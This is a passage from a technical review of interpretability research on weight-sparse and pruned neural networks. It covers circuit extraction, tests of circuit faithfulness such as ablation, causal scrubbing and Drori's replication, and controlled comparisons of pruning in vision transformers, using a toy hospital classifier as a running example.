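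In a network of fixed size, deleting more weights makes the circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves the predictions and makes the circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Longer training didn't help, because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

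The developers conclude that their method can't produce interpretable versions of the most capable language models. Even if it could, the circuits for complicated behaviour would be enormous. One of the developers calls the cost "terrible" in an online comment about the difference between activation, circuit, and weight sparsity. The developer says the advantage of zero weights is that researchers can be certain most parts of the model don't interact. In a dense model, researchers have to work out which of the many small weights matter and which are interference between unrelated features.

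The extra computation would matter far less for a small medical classifier, because a network the size of LeNet-300-100 needs little computation even after a 1,000-fold increase. It is less clear that the method would work as well there. Python rules such as "close a string with the quote that opened it" are exact and have short descriptions, but a diagnosis that depends weakly on each of fifty measurements may not have a small circuit, however the network is trained.

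### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges", which translate the values at each layer of one model into values for the other. The training objective rewarded accurate translations, and it also rewarded hybrids that started in one model and finished in the other for giving the same output as the dense model.

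They then found a channel in the sparse model that stores the quote type, and calculated how its value would have to change to turn a double quote into a single one. They used a bridge to translate this change for the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's answer again moved in the expected direction, but less sharply.

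These tests show that the translated changes affect the dense model in a sensible way, but showing that it goes through the same steps as the sparse model would require tests of whole circuits. The work covers only two tasks and a dense model of four layers, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary.

### Rewarding separate clusters

Gao and colleagues didn't ask for modules. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained for them directly. They divided the units on both sides of a weight matrix into clusters and measured "clusterability":

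C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if the clusters are completely separate. With k clusters of equal size and weights placed at random, C is about 1/k. The best division found for a layer of an ordinary image classifier into two clusters had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

Squaring makes large weights count more, so a weak connection between clusters barely lowers C. In the first layer of the hospital network from the theory section, the four weights inside the modules are all 1 or −1, and the crossing weight is 0.1. This gives C = 4/4.01, or 99.8%, although the crossing connection accounts for most of the example patient's score.

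To make networks more modular, Golechha and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimizes to

prediction error − λC

with λ usually set to 40. They assigned the units to four equal clusters arbitrarily, because a more careful assignment at the start made no lasting difference. In a small transformer that learned modular addition, this separated the clusters completely, and the model still solved the task.

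Golechha and colleagues next switched off one cluster to test whether it was necessary, then all the others to test whether it was sufficient on its own. In a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, one cluster could recognize trucks on its own, and the network failed on trucks without it. Another specialized mainly in ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They speculate that this is because all three have a pointed front.

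The truck cluster's specialization was real, but training for modularity hadn't caused it. Networks trained without the reward for clusterability also had clusters that specialized in particular classes. The truck cluster looks like the kind of module that could explain a classification, so without the same test on ordinary networks, which is easy to leave out, it would be very persuasive evidence that training for modularity produces such modules.

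An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the classes. The later paper still reports smaller circuits but finds no extra specialization, and concludes that the modules didn't bring the expected interpretability benefits.

The results for language models were no better. When Gemma was trained on chemistry questions, its clusters hardly specialized in any type of question, with or without the reward, and the modular version answered less accurately. In 80% of cases, no cluster in the modular version of GPT-2 could predict the next token by itself. Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail.

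The evidence for smaller circuits comes from an algorithm that repeatedly removes connections that don't contribute to recognizing a class. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. Having fewer connections between clusters can't fully explain this difference. Only 1,024 of the modular network's 271,424 parameters (0.4%) connected different clusters, so training must also have reorganized the rest of the network.

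The same figures show that only a small part of the network was modular. The pixels pass through many shared weights that aren't divided into clusters, so even completely separate clusters wouldn't reveal which groups of pixels belong together.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that modular networks are simpler. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and a network is linear as long as none of its units switches. Four units have up to 2⁴ = 16 on/off patterns. If the units form two modules of two, Golechha and colleagues add the modules' patterns instead of multiplying them, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. The network can still have 16 patterns, because any pattern in one module can occur with any pattern in the other. But a reader who studies the modules separately has only eight cases to learn, as long as later layers just add the modules' outputs. If a later ReLU unit takes input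 from both modules, the combinations matter again.

### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse training makes a network easier to interpret, we should be able to explain its individual weights, not only hand-picked circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this on MLP weights in four language models. The procedure sets one weight to zero and records where in a text the model's predictions change most. A large language model then proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function.

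To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Removing the weight everywhere increases the loss, and "recovery" is the share of that increase that this prevents. They then do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should prevent hardly any of the increase. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it where the rule applies limits the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 90%. If the increase is 0.0009 in the reverse test, that test prevents only 10%, which is the share of the effect the rule misses. A rule passes if recovery is at least 75% and the reverse figure is at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half the text, since a rule that always applies would recover everything.

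The researchers repeated the test on new text, then on ten more samples to remove weights that had passed by luck. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. Drori trained the two story models with the same architecture but kept only one sparse during training.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
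| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.)

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a reliable explanation as weights in the other. The gap is much smaller in the first column, because a language model can find a rule that happens to fit almost any weight on a given text. Labels for parts of a network that are based on examples should therefore be checked on new examples.

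Some of the successful rules are very precise. One weight in the Python model matters only at the words "import" and "from". A unit that responds to numbers has nine input weights, with separate rules for cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable explanation. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because nearly all the rules cover only two or three neighbouring tokens. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The percentages vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, though the order of the four models stays the same.

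A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters, but not what effect it has. In a hospital classifier, it would be useful to know that a weight matters when the patient has a fever, but a doctor would still need to know whether the weight raises or lowers the score and what happens to its contribution later in the network.

### Making dense weights sparse afterwards

Training a sparse model from the beginning is expensive, and the result is a different model from the one people use. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, therefore start with a finished dense model and rewrite its weight matrices. They approximate each matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

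W ≈ AB

Replacing a weight matrix with the product of two matrices, A and B, inserts a row of new units between the inputs and outputs. A determines which inputs each new unit reads, and B determines which outputs it adds to. For example, if three inputs connect to three outputs and all nine weights are 1, a single new unit can add up the inputs and pass the total to each output. This takes six connections instead of nine, and the unit has a clear role. Pruning couldn't remove any of the original nine weights without changing the result.

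Most matrices don't factor this neatly, so Yan and colleagues limit the number of nonzero entries and minimize the error on values that occur in the model. Minimizing the error in the weights instead brought the product closer to the original matrix (an error of 37% rather than 41% at one level of sparsity) but made the model's predictions worse. Here too, the weights alone were a poor guide to what the network does with real inputs.

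When they replaced one matrix, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from two other methods to preserve the same behaviour on four language tasks in GPT-2. They found the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Exact factorizations with dense matrices needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity rather than from the extra units. As with Gao and colleagues' comparison, though, counting connections favours sparse units, because including a dense unit adds all its connections to the count.

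Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices:

| Model | Training text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized GPT-2 | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Factorized GPT-2 after finetuning | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

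The finetuned version matches the sparse model with less than 1% of the text. But the finetuning trained it to predict text well without requiring it to imitate the original GPT-2, so it may reach its answers differently, like a pruned classifier after recovery training.

The circuits from the two models were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, including the "John and Mary" task from the background section, the circuits from the model trained to be sparse failed the test of necessity, because removing them barely reduced the model's preference for the right answer and sometimes increased it.

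Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing a circuit did severe damage. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Yan and colleagues' sparse model had about a third as many nonzero weights as the dense matrices, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept one weight in a thousand. The tasks also differed, and Yan and colleagues chose the circuit's units by estimating each unit's effect separately instead of training a mask. If two units can do the same job, removing one may change little, so a method that scores units one at a time can miss both.

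## Interventions: is an extracted circuit what the network really uses?

A circuit can pass the usual tests and still leave out much of what the network does, so removing it and checking for damage can't settle whether it is faithful. Jacob Drori's February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, gives several examples. Drori's circuits were small and readable and gave the right answers, but they often worked differently from the models they came from.

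### Keeping the circuit and removing the circuit

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate only the circuit and check whether the behaviour breaks down.

Sufficiency tests can mislead when the deleted parts cancel each other out. Suppose three units add +5, −5 and +1 to the "admit" logit, and the hospital admits a patient when the total is above 0.

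| Units deleted | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Admit |
| +5 and −5 | 1 | Admit |
| Only +5 | −4 | Send home |
| Only −5 | 6 | Admit |
| Only +1 | 0 | Send home |

The +1 unit is sufficient, since deleting the other two changes nothing. It is also necessary, since without it the total is 0 and the patient is sent home. But a circuit containing only this unit leaves out the +5 and −5 units, which each move the total five times as much. For another patient, those two units might add +2 and −8. The network's total would then be −5 and the hospital would send that patient home, while the circuit would still give a total of 1.

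A search for small circuits is likely to run into such cancellations, because it selects sets of units whose removal does no harm. With 20 units outside the circuit, there are over a million possible subsets to delete, and the search can succeed by finding just one whose removal preserves the right answers. A researcher who commented on Drori's post had seen this when pruning large graphs of a language model's computations, and thinks almost any result is possible with very few nodes. Testing on more varied inputs helps, because the cancellation then has to hold for all of them.

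After the search, Gao and colleagues also fit a multiplier and a constant to correct their circuits' logits, which are often badly scaled. They say it is unclear whether this is legitimate in general. With this correction, a circuit only has to push the logits in the right direction, not by the right amount.

A faithful circuit can fail a necessity test if the network has a backup for it, and an irrelevant circuit can pass if the replacement value itself lowers accuracy. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, consider ablations whose replacement value carries no information about the current input. Suppose accuracy falls to 60% when the replacement is zero and to 85% when it is the mean. Both ablations remove the same information, so its loss can't explain the 25-point difference.

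Tests of published circuits from dense language models found similar gaps. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three such circuits differed most from the full model. Two circuits, one for the "John and Mary" task and one that completes the documentation of Python functions, failed to behave like the full model. Yet the documentation circuit passed a test for superfluous parts in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A circuit can therefore be missing important parts even when every part it includes is useful.

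### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can copy in the value a unit has on another input, rather than replacing its value with zero or an average. If a unit stores the type of an opening quote, copying its value from a double-quoted string into a single-quoted one should make the model close the string with a double quote. If it does, that is evidence about what the unit carries, whereas deleting the unit could show only that it matters. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

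The choice of inputs affects what an intervention can detect. In Gao and colleagues' task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, the two examples in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping values within a pair therefore leaves the name unchanged, so the test can't detect the part of the circuit that copies it. They report that it was easier to find circuits that scored well with such swaps than with mean ablation, but that these circuits were less satisfying on inspection.

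Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns swapping into a test of a whole explanation. The researcher first states what each relevant part of the network computes and which inputs it uses. Suppose a network takes three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that unit A checks whether the first is above 3, unit B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output is "yes" if either check succeeds. Unit C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. This explanation permits two kinds of replacement:

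- Values with the same meaning should be interchangeable. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's value on one of these inputs should work equally well on the other.
- Irrelevant values can come from any input. The second and third numbers that feed into A can be random, and so can everything that feeds into C.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements at once as the explanation allows. If performance drops, the explanation is missing something, but it could still be wrong if performance holds, because the test only checks which inputs a unit groups together. For example, the test can't distinguish a unit that is active above 3 from one that is active at 3 or below, because both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

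In the small hospital network from the theory section, this test would expose the crossing connection, because giving unit A another patient's blood pressure changes the logit.

When ablating a unit, Redwood Research prefers to replace its value with one from a random input, rather than with zero or the mean, because this keeps the unit's normal range of values and removes only its connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network.

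Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Values that supposedly mean the same thing are interchangeable in some tasks but not in others. Even a test that replaces only irrelevant values proved much harder to pass than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual internal states should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search tries many combinations and keeps those that perform well, so it can find the rare cases in which an unusual state helps.

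### Drori's replication

Drori trained two-layer language models on short stories. One was dense, and the sparse ones kept between one weight in 64 and one in 500. Drori then extracted circuits for three tasks:

- continuing "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same kind of sentence about Mia with "she"
- continuing "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person named
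- choosing between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a short sentence.

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits Drori examined also looked interpretable, but Drori found problems when comparing them with the full models.

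In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that follows male names with "is" and female names with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough to reach a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving the target word a probability of about 95%. The search probably created this circuit through its choice of what to delete, because a model trained on stories would not be expected to contain one for this nonsense rule. It is somewhat reassuring that the ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes.

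Another circuit left out a step that the full model performs. In the full model, an attention component attends strongly to the name when the model chooses between "he" and "she". The extracted circuit contains none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the component attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the component copies from nodes that are strongly active at names and barely active elsewhere. Suppose such a node has the value 6 at the name and 0 at five other words. With 95% of the attention on the name, the component copies 5.7, and with equal attention it copies 1. Either value can be enough to select the right pronoun, but the circuit doesn't show that the full model attends strongly to the name.

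Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another seemed to detect questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. A third tracked the gender of the first person named, but only in the circuit.

A node can change its role even though its weights stay the same, because deleting other nodes changes its inputs. For example, let N be 1 for any name, let F be 1 for a female name, and suppose a node computes 2N − 2F. It is 2 for male names and 0 for female ones. If the search deletes N by setting it to zero, the node becomes 0 for male names and −2 for female ones. The difference between the two groups is still 2, so the later parts of the circuit can still choose the right pronoun. But the node is now nonzero only for female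 names, whereas in the full model it is nonzero only for male names. The label "detects female names" would therefore fit the circuit but be wrong for the full model.

A hospital that uses the pruned classifier itself has less reason to doubt that an extracted circuit is what the network really uses, because the units' roles in the pruned network are their real roles. The doubt applies again if someone uses the pruned network to explain the dense original, or removes a module from the network to study it separately.

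### A hundred searches in the same model

Drori also tested whether circuits behave like the full model on slightly different inputs. In the task with two people, all the examples used for the search named one man and one woman, so two rules gave the right answer:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. After "when rita was at the house, mia hugged", matching the gender of the first name gives "her", while choosing the opposite gender to the second name gives "him".

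The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the examples, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, because they had captured only the rule about the second name.

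The search may not have invented this rule. If the full model contains both rules and their effects on the logits add up, they work together when the genders differ and against each other when the genders match. A probability of 0.89 corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 between the right and wrong logits, and 0.81 to a gap of about 1.45, so

first-name rule + second-name rule ≈ 2.1

first-name rule − second-name rule ≈ 1.45

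This gives about 1.8 for the first-name rule and 0.3 for the second-name rule. The calculation is rough, and sentences about two people of the same gender may be harder for some other reason. But it suggests how a search could turn a minor influence into the whole explanation.

A gap of 0.3 alone would give the right pronoun a probability of only about 57%, while the target loss of 0.15 requires about 86%, so something has to amplify the weaker rule. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, can do this because it divides each token's list of numbers by their typical size to keep their overall scale constant.

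Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in favour of the right word, and the typical size of the list is 20. Dividing by that size gives them a combined effect of 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only one of these nodes also loses most of the other numbers in the list, so the typical size might fall to 2. That node then has an effect of 1/2 = 0.5, which makes it look as important as all ten together. Dividing by the original 20 would give it an effect of only 1/20 = 0.05.

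Drori tested this by making the circuits use the divisors from the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that some of the small circuits had depended on the amplification. Circuits extracted this way did better on people of the same gender in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in a model with 1,024. All 100 searches for a given model and task shared the same settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference.

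### Is the model at fault, or the search?

Drori blames the extraction method for these results and says they reveal little about whether sparse training itself is promising. Other evidence supports this view. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes that they then observed in the full model, which would be surprising if the circuit were an artefact. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests the effect of removing one weight from an otherwise intact model, so its results don't depend on an extracted circuit.

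Drori also departed from Gao and colleagues' method by replacing the values of deleted nodes with zeros instead of their averages, because this usually produced smaller circuits. One commenter was surprised, having generally found the opposite. Drori now thinks that averages may have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

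Drori's criticism applies more strongly to the finding that circuits in sparse models are 16 times smaller, because that finding relies on the search to find circuits in both models. If the search leaves out more from one model than from the other, the ratio could be wrong in either direction. Drori proposes designing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and repeating the comparison.

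Gao and colleagues' necessity test makes it less likely that the circuits consist of nodes the network doesn't use, but it is only a partial answer, because the +1 unit in the cancellation example passed the same test. Drori tried a stricter measure, which ranks every node in the model by how much damage removing it does and counts how many of the top 20 are in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the measure may be too strict, because many of the nodes missing from the circuits had no clear meaning and perhaps only keep the model's values in their normal range.

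The commenter who described the cancellations proposes deleting random subsets of the units outside the circuit, rather than all of them. In the cancellation example, the +1 unit is the circuit, and each of the other two units can be kept or deleted. The four combinations give totals of 1, −4, 6 and 1. Their average is 1, the same as the full network's total, so averaging would hide the problem. Checking the decision for each combination shows that the patient would be sent home in one of the four.

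An adversarial version searches for the subset whose deletion does the most damage. Here it would delete only the +5 unit. With larger circuits, this search finds the problem in fewer trials than testing random subsets, but an unrestricted search can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each input. The commenter's team therefore searches for one subset to use on a whole batch of inputs. In a modular classifier, the same method could find the combination of crossing connections whose deletion changes the most decisions.

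### Matching the network instead of the labels

The nonsense task was possible because the search rewarded a chosen answer whether or not the full model would give it. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, had already used a different goal. They picked one channel of a trained image classifier and looked for a small circuit that reproduces that channel's values. If f(x) is the value in the full network and f̂(x) the value in the pruned one, they minimize

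Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)|

over a set of images. Each weight must either keep its original value or become zero. They rule out finetuning because they want circuits that already exist in the network.

The researchers choose which kernels to keep by estimating how much each one affects the target channel. A kernel is a small grid of weights that connects two channels. One estimate multiplies the kernel's output by the target's sensitivity to small changes in that output. In four types of network, choosing kernels by such estimates preserved the target channels better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights.

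Some channels could be pruned much further than others. In an AlexNet trained with a sparsity penalty, each of 896 channels kept a correlation above 0.99 with its original values when half of the relevant kernels remained. When one kernel in a thousand remained, only some channels were still well preserved. For one channel of AlexNet, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce values highly correlated with the originals. The resulting diagram suggests that the channel responds mainly to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although a synthetic image optimized to excite the channel in the full network looks much more complicated.

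Hamblin and colleagues also studied a channel that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. They extracted one circuit to preserve its response to the dogs and another to preserve its response to the metal. At high sparsity, each circuit lost the response to the other kind of image. The two circuits shared much of their first layer but differed in later layers. As a control, the researchers pooled the dog and metal images, split them at random into two halves, and extracted a circuit for each half. These two circuits were nearly the same, so the earlier separation came from the difference between dogs and metal, not from running the search twice.

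Matching the full network's values rules out a circuit that computes a rule the network doesn't follow. It also makes accidental cancellations less likely, because the circuit has to track a range of values over as many as 2,000 images. But the comparison covers only the target channel, so the earlier steps could still differ. Correlation also ignores scale, so a circuit whose values are all ten times too small could score a perfect 1. Testing a modular classifier would require the same comparison at several points along each module, measuring differences in value as well as correlations.

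### Explanations that skip a step

A 2026 study of transcoders found another way that a preference for simplicity can produce an unfaithful account. A transcoder substitutes for an MLP layer by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the predictions for later layers. Researchers then trace circuits through the substitute, hoping that the original network works the same way.

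*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network with a known algorithm. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four units:

e = max(0, a − b − 1)  f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1)  h = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

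i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's values on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table and predicted the final answer directly. Disabling the second-layer unit in the real network removes the answer, although a reader of the transcoder's circuit would expect no computation in that layer.

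The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features, but adds much less when one feature writes to additional layers. In one common version, a feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four separate features that each write to one layer add 4.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. When Gemma-2-2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell", the cross-layer transcoder suggests that the model has simply memorized the text. Per-layer transcoders suggest that general features for lists of verbs contribute to the prediction. Nobody knows the true circuit, so either account could be more accurate.

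Georg Lange, who worked on the study, argued online that faithfulness requires more than behaving like the original network on new kinds of input, because two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. Similarly, the two hospital networks in the theory section agree on every realistic patient, so testing more patients would never distinguish them, but changing only the blood pressure that feeds into A would.

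### A test plan for a modular classifier

These tests can be combined to check developers' claims that a pruned classifier's modules explain its decisions. In the small hospital network, for example, A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃), B = max(0, x₃ − x₄), and the "admit" logit is 2A − B. If the "send home" logit is always 17, the hospital admits patients whose "admit" logit is above 17.

| Patient | Temperature, white cells, blood pressure, pulse | A | B | "Admit" logit | Decision |
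|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 100, 99 | 12 | 1 | 23 | Admit |
| Second | 3, 2, 80, 70 | 13 | 10 | 16 | Send home |

The first test is to swap one feature subgroup between two patients, after writing down the expected result. If the first patient is given the second patient's blood pressure and pulse, then according to the drawing, A should stay at 12 and B should become 10, for a logit of 24 − 10 = 14. In fact, A falls to 10 and the logit is 20 − 10 = 10. Such an error means the drawing is wrong about what the subgroup does, either because information crosses between modules or because someone has misunderstood a module's function. The test needs many pairs of patients, preferably ones whose swapped measurements still make medical sense.

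The next test is to cut the crossing connections without retraining the network, since retraining could hide the damage. Replacing the crossing value with its average disturbs the network less than deleting it. If the average blood pressure is 90, the connection adds 9 to A for every patient. The first patient's logit drops from 23 to 21 and the second's rises from 16 to 18, so the hospital would now admit both. The test should count changed decisions as well as measure accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while different patients get the wrong result. If many decisions change, the crossing connections belong in the explanation. Such damage is expected when the modules have to combine their information, as in the exclusive-or rule, and the explanation then has to describe how they combine it.

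Even a good result could just mean that the network tolerates small changes, so the third test compares the modules with random partitions that have the same number of units in each layer. A random partition usually has more connections between its groups, so it is fairer to cut the same number of connections, of similar strength, in each partition than to cut them all. If the proposed modules do no better than the random groups, the evidence doesn't support these boundaries. With 19 random partitions, a proposed partition that is no better than random would still come first one time in 20.

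The fourth test uses patients who differ from those in the original data, such as people with a high fever and a normal pulse. The explanation passes if it predicts the network's outputs for these patients, even when the network's diagnoses are wrong. If it fails here but succeeded on the original patients, it may rest on a shortcut like the second-name rule, which fits the familiar cases but isn't how the network decides.

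The final check is to repeat the procedure with different random seeds. The first step is to rerun only the search for modules on the same trained network, as Drori did with circuits. If the modules change, at least some of the drawings reflect the search more than the network, and none should count as the explanation until other tests favour it. The second step is to prune and train the classifier again from new starting weights. If the modules differ only between these separately trained networks, each drawing may be faithful to its own network, but the feature subgroups aren't a stable finding about the disease.

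## Controlled comparisons: does pruning a trained classifier simplify its decisions?

Gao and colleagues' circuits came from networks that were already sparse for much of their training. CRESPR and similar methods prune a classifier that has already learned its task, which may be a harder case because the classifier learned its computation with all its weights available. To find out whether pruning simplifies its decisions, researchers have to compare the pruned classifier with the dense original and account for the retraining that usually follows pruning.

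The most careful comparison of this kind is Zhang's study of vision transformers, whose weights became more modular while their circuits got no smaller.

### Earlier studies of single units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered whether pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing clutter, make it harder to interpret by forcing several concepts into each unit, or do neither. They pruned ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and retrained it almost from the beginning after each round.

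They then used network dissection to look for units that respond to a recognizable concept. This method compares the parts of an image where a unit is strongly active with the parts people have labelled as, say, "dog" or "striped". It divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, and counts the unit as interpretable if the result is above 0.05.

This is a lenient standard. If a unit is strongly active on 100 pixels, dogs cover 200, and 30 pixels belong to both, the score is 30/270, or 0.11. The unit counts as a dog detector even though 70 of its 100 pixels show something else.

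The number of interpretable units, out of 2,048, stayed about the same until roughly 17% of the weights were left. With further pruning, both that number and accuracy fell. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units, so this measure gave no evidence that it removed anything that had made units hard to interpret.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, came to a similar conclusion after applying three kinds of pruning to GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. Their interpretability score estimates how well someone could predict which images excite a unit after seeing examples that excite it strongly or weakly. The score's correlation with the pruning rate was only 0.092. Networks that classified 0.1% of images correctly, which is no better than guessing, could also score high. This is plausible, because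 a network whose units respond only to colours would be predictable but nearly useless for classifying images.

*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports a small result in the other direction. After several rounds of pruning, some units began to respond to simple concepts such as colours, even though the researchers had reset the remaining weights to their random starting values. The improvement must have come from the choice of which weights to delete.

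Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, studied attribution maps, which mark the pixels that seem to have mattered for a classification. They measured how much of the marking fell inside the object's outline. Light pruning (15% and about 26% of the weights) improved both this measure and accuracy in two convolutional networks, but no amount of pruning improved both in the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

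The improvements may not come from sparsity, though. Cassano and colleagues retrained the networks after every round of pruning, so the pruned versions had more training than the dense ones. Maps also score higher on the measure if they look right to people. If a network recognizes a fish by the water around it, a map that correctly marks the water gets a low score.

None of these studies tested whether the decisions became simpler. Even if every unit in a network had a clear meaning, each decision could still depend on thousands of units.

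### Separating pruning from retraining

Zhang's main experiments use DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The unpruned model classifies 83.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly choosing them by Sun and colleagues' score, which multiplies a weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input. To recover accuracy, Zhang either finetuned the pruned networks on labelled images or distilled the dense network into them. Accuracy was then about 80% with 70% of the weights deleted and about 62% with 90% deleted.

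As a control, Zhang finetuned the dense network in the same way without pruning it. Finetuning alone lowered its accuracy to 81.6%. Comparing the pruned network with this control, rather than with the original, separates the effect of pruning from that of finetuning.

One single-unit measure shows why the control matters. For each class, Zhang took the 50 units in the network's last block with the largest estimated effect on that class and scored how reliably each unit's value separates images of that class from other images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

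| Network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dense | 0.853 |
| Dense, finetuned | 0.773 |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 0.791 |

Without the middle row, pruning would seem to have made the units less specific to particular classes. In fact, finetuning caused the whole drop, and pruning reversed a little of it. (In DeiT-B, an older relative of DeiT-III, pruning made the units less specific, so even the direction of its effect isn't stable.)

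Zhang made 14 comparisons of this kind, covering single units, attribution maps and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a network's values as a small number of active features. In 10 of them, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%. Gentler finetuning, which lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, still changed most of the measures at least as much as pruning did. Von Rad and Seuffert also trained their dense network for 50 extra rounds, but they used it to check the accuracy results and didn't report its interpretability score.

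Attribution maps needed a further control. In the deletion test, researchers remove an image's pixels in the map's order of importance and record the network's confidence as they go. A low average confidence counts as good because it suggests the map ranked the important pixels first.

| Network | Pixels removed in the map's order | Pixels removed in random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
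| 70% pruned, finetuned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned, finetuned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

Pruning improves the usual score, shown in the first column, because it makes the networks more fragile, not because the maps explain their decisions better. The pruned networks lose confidence whichever pixels are removed, and at 90% sparsity the map's order is hardly better than a random one.

### Comparing circuits fairly

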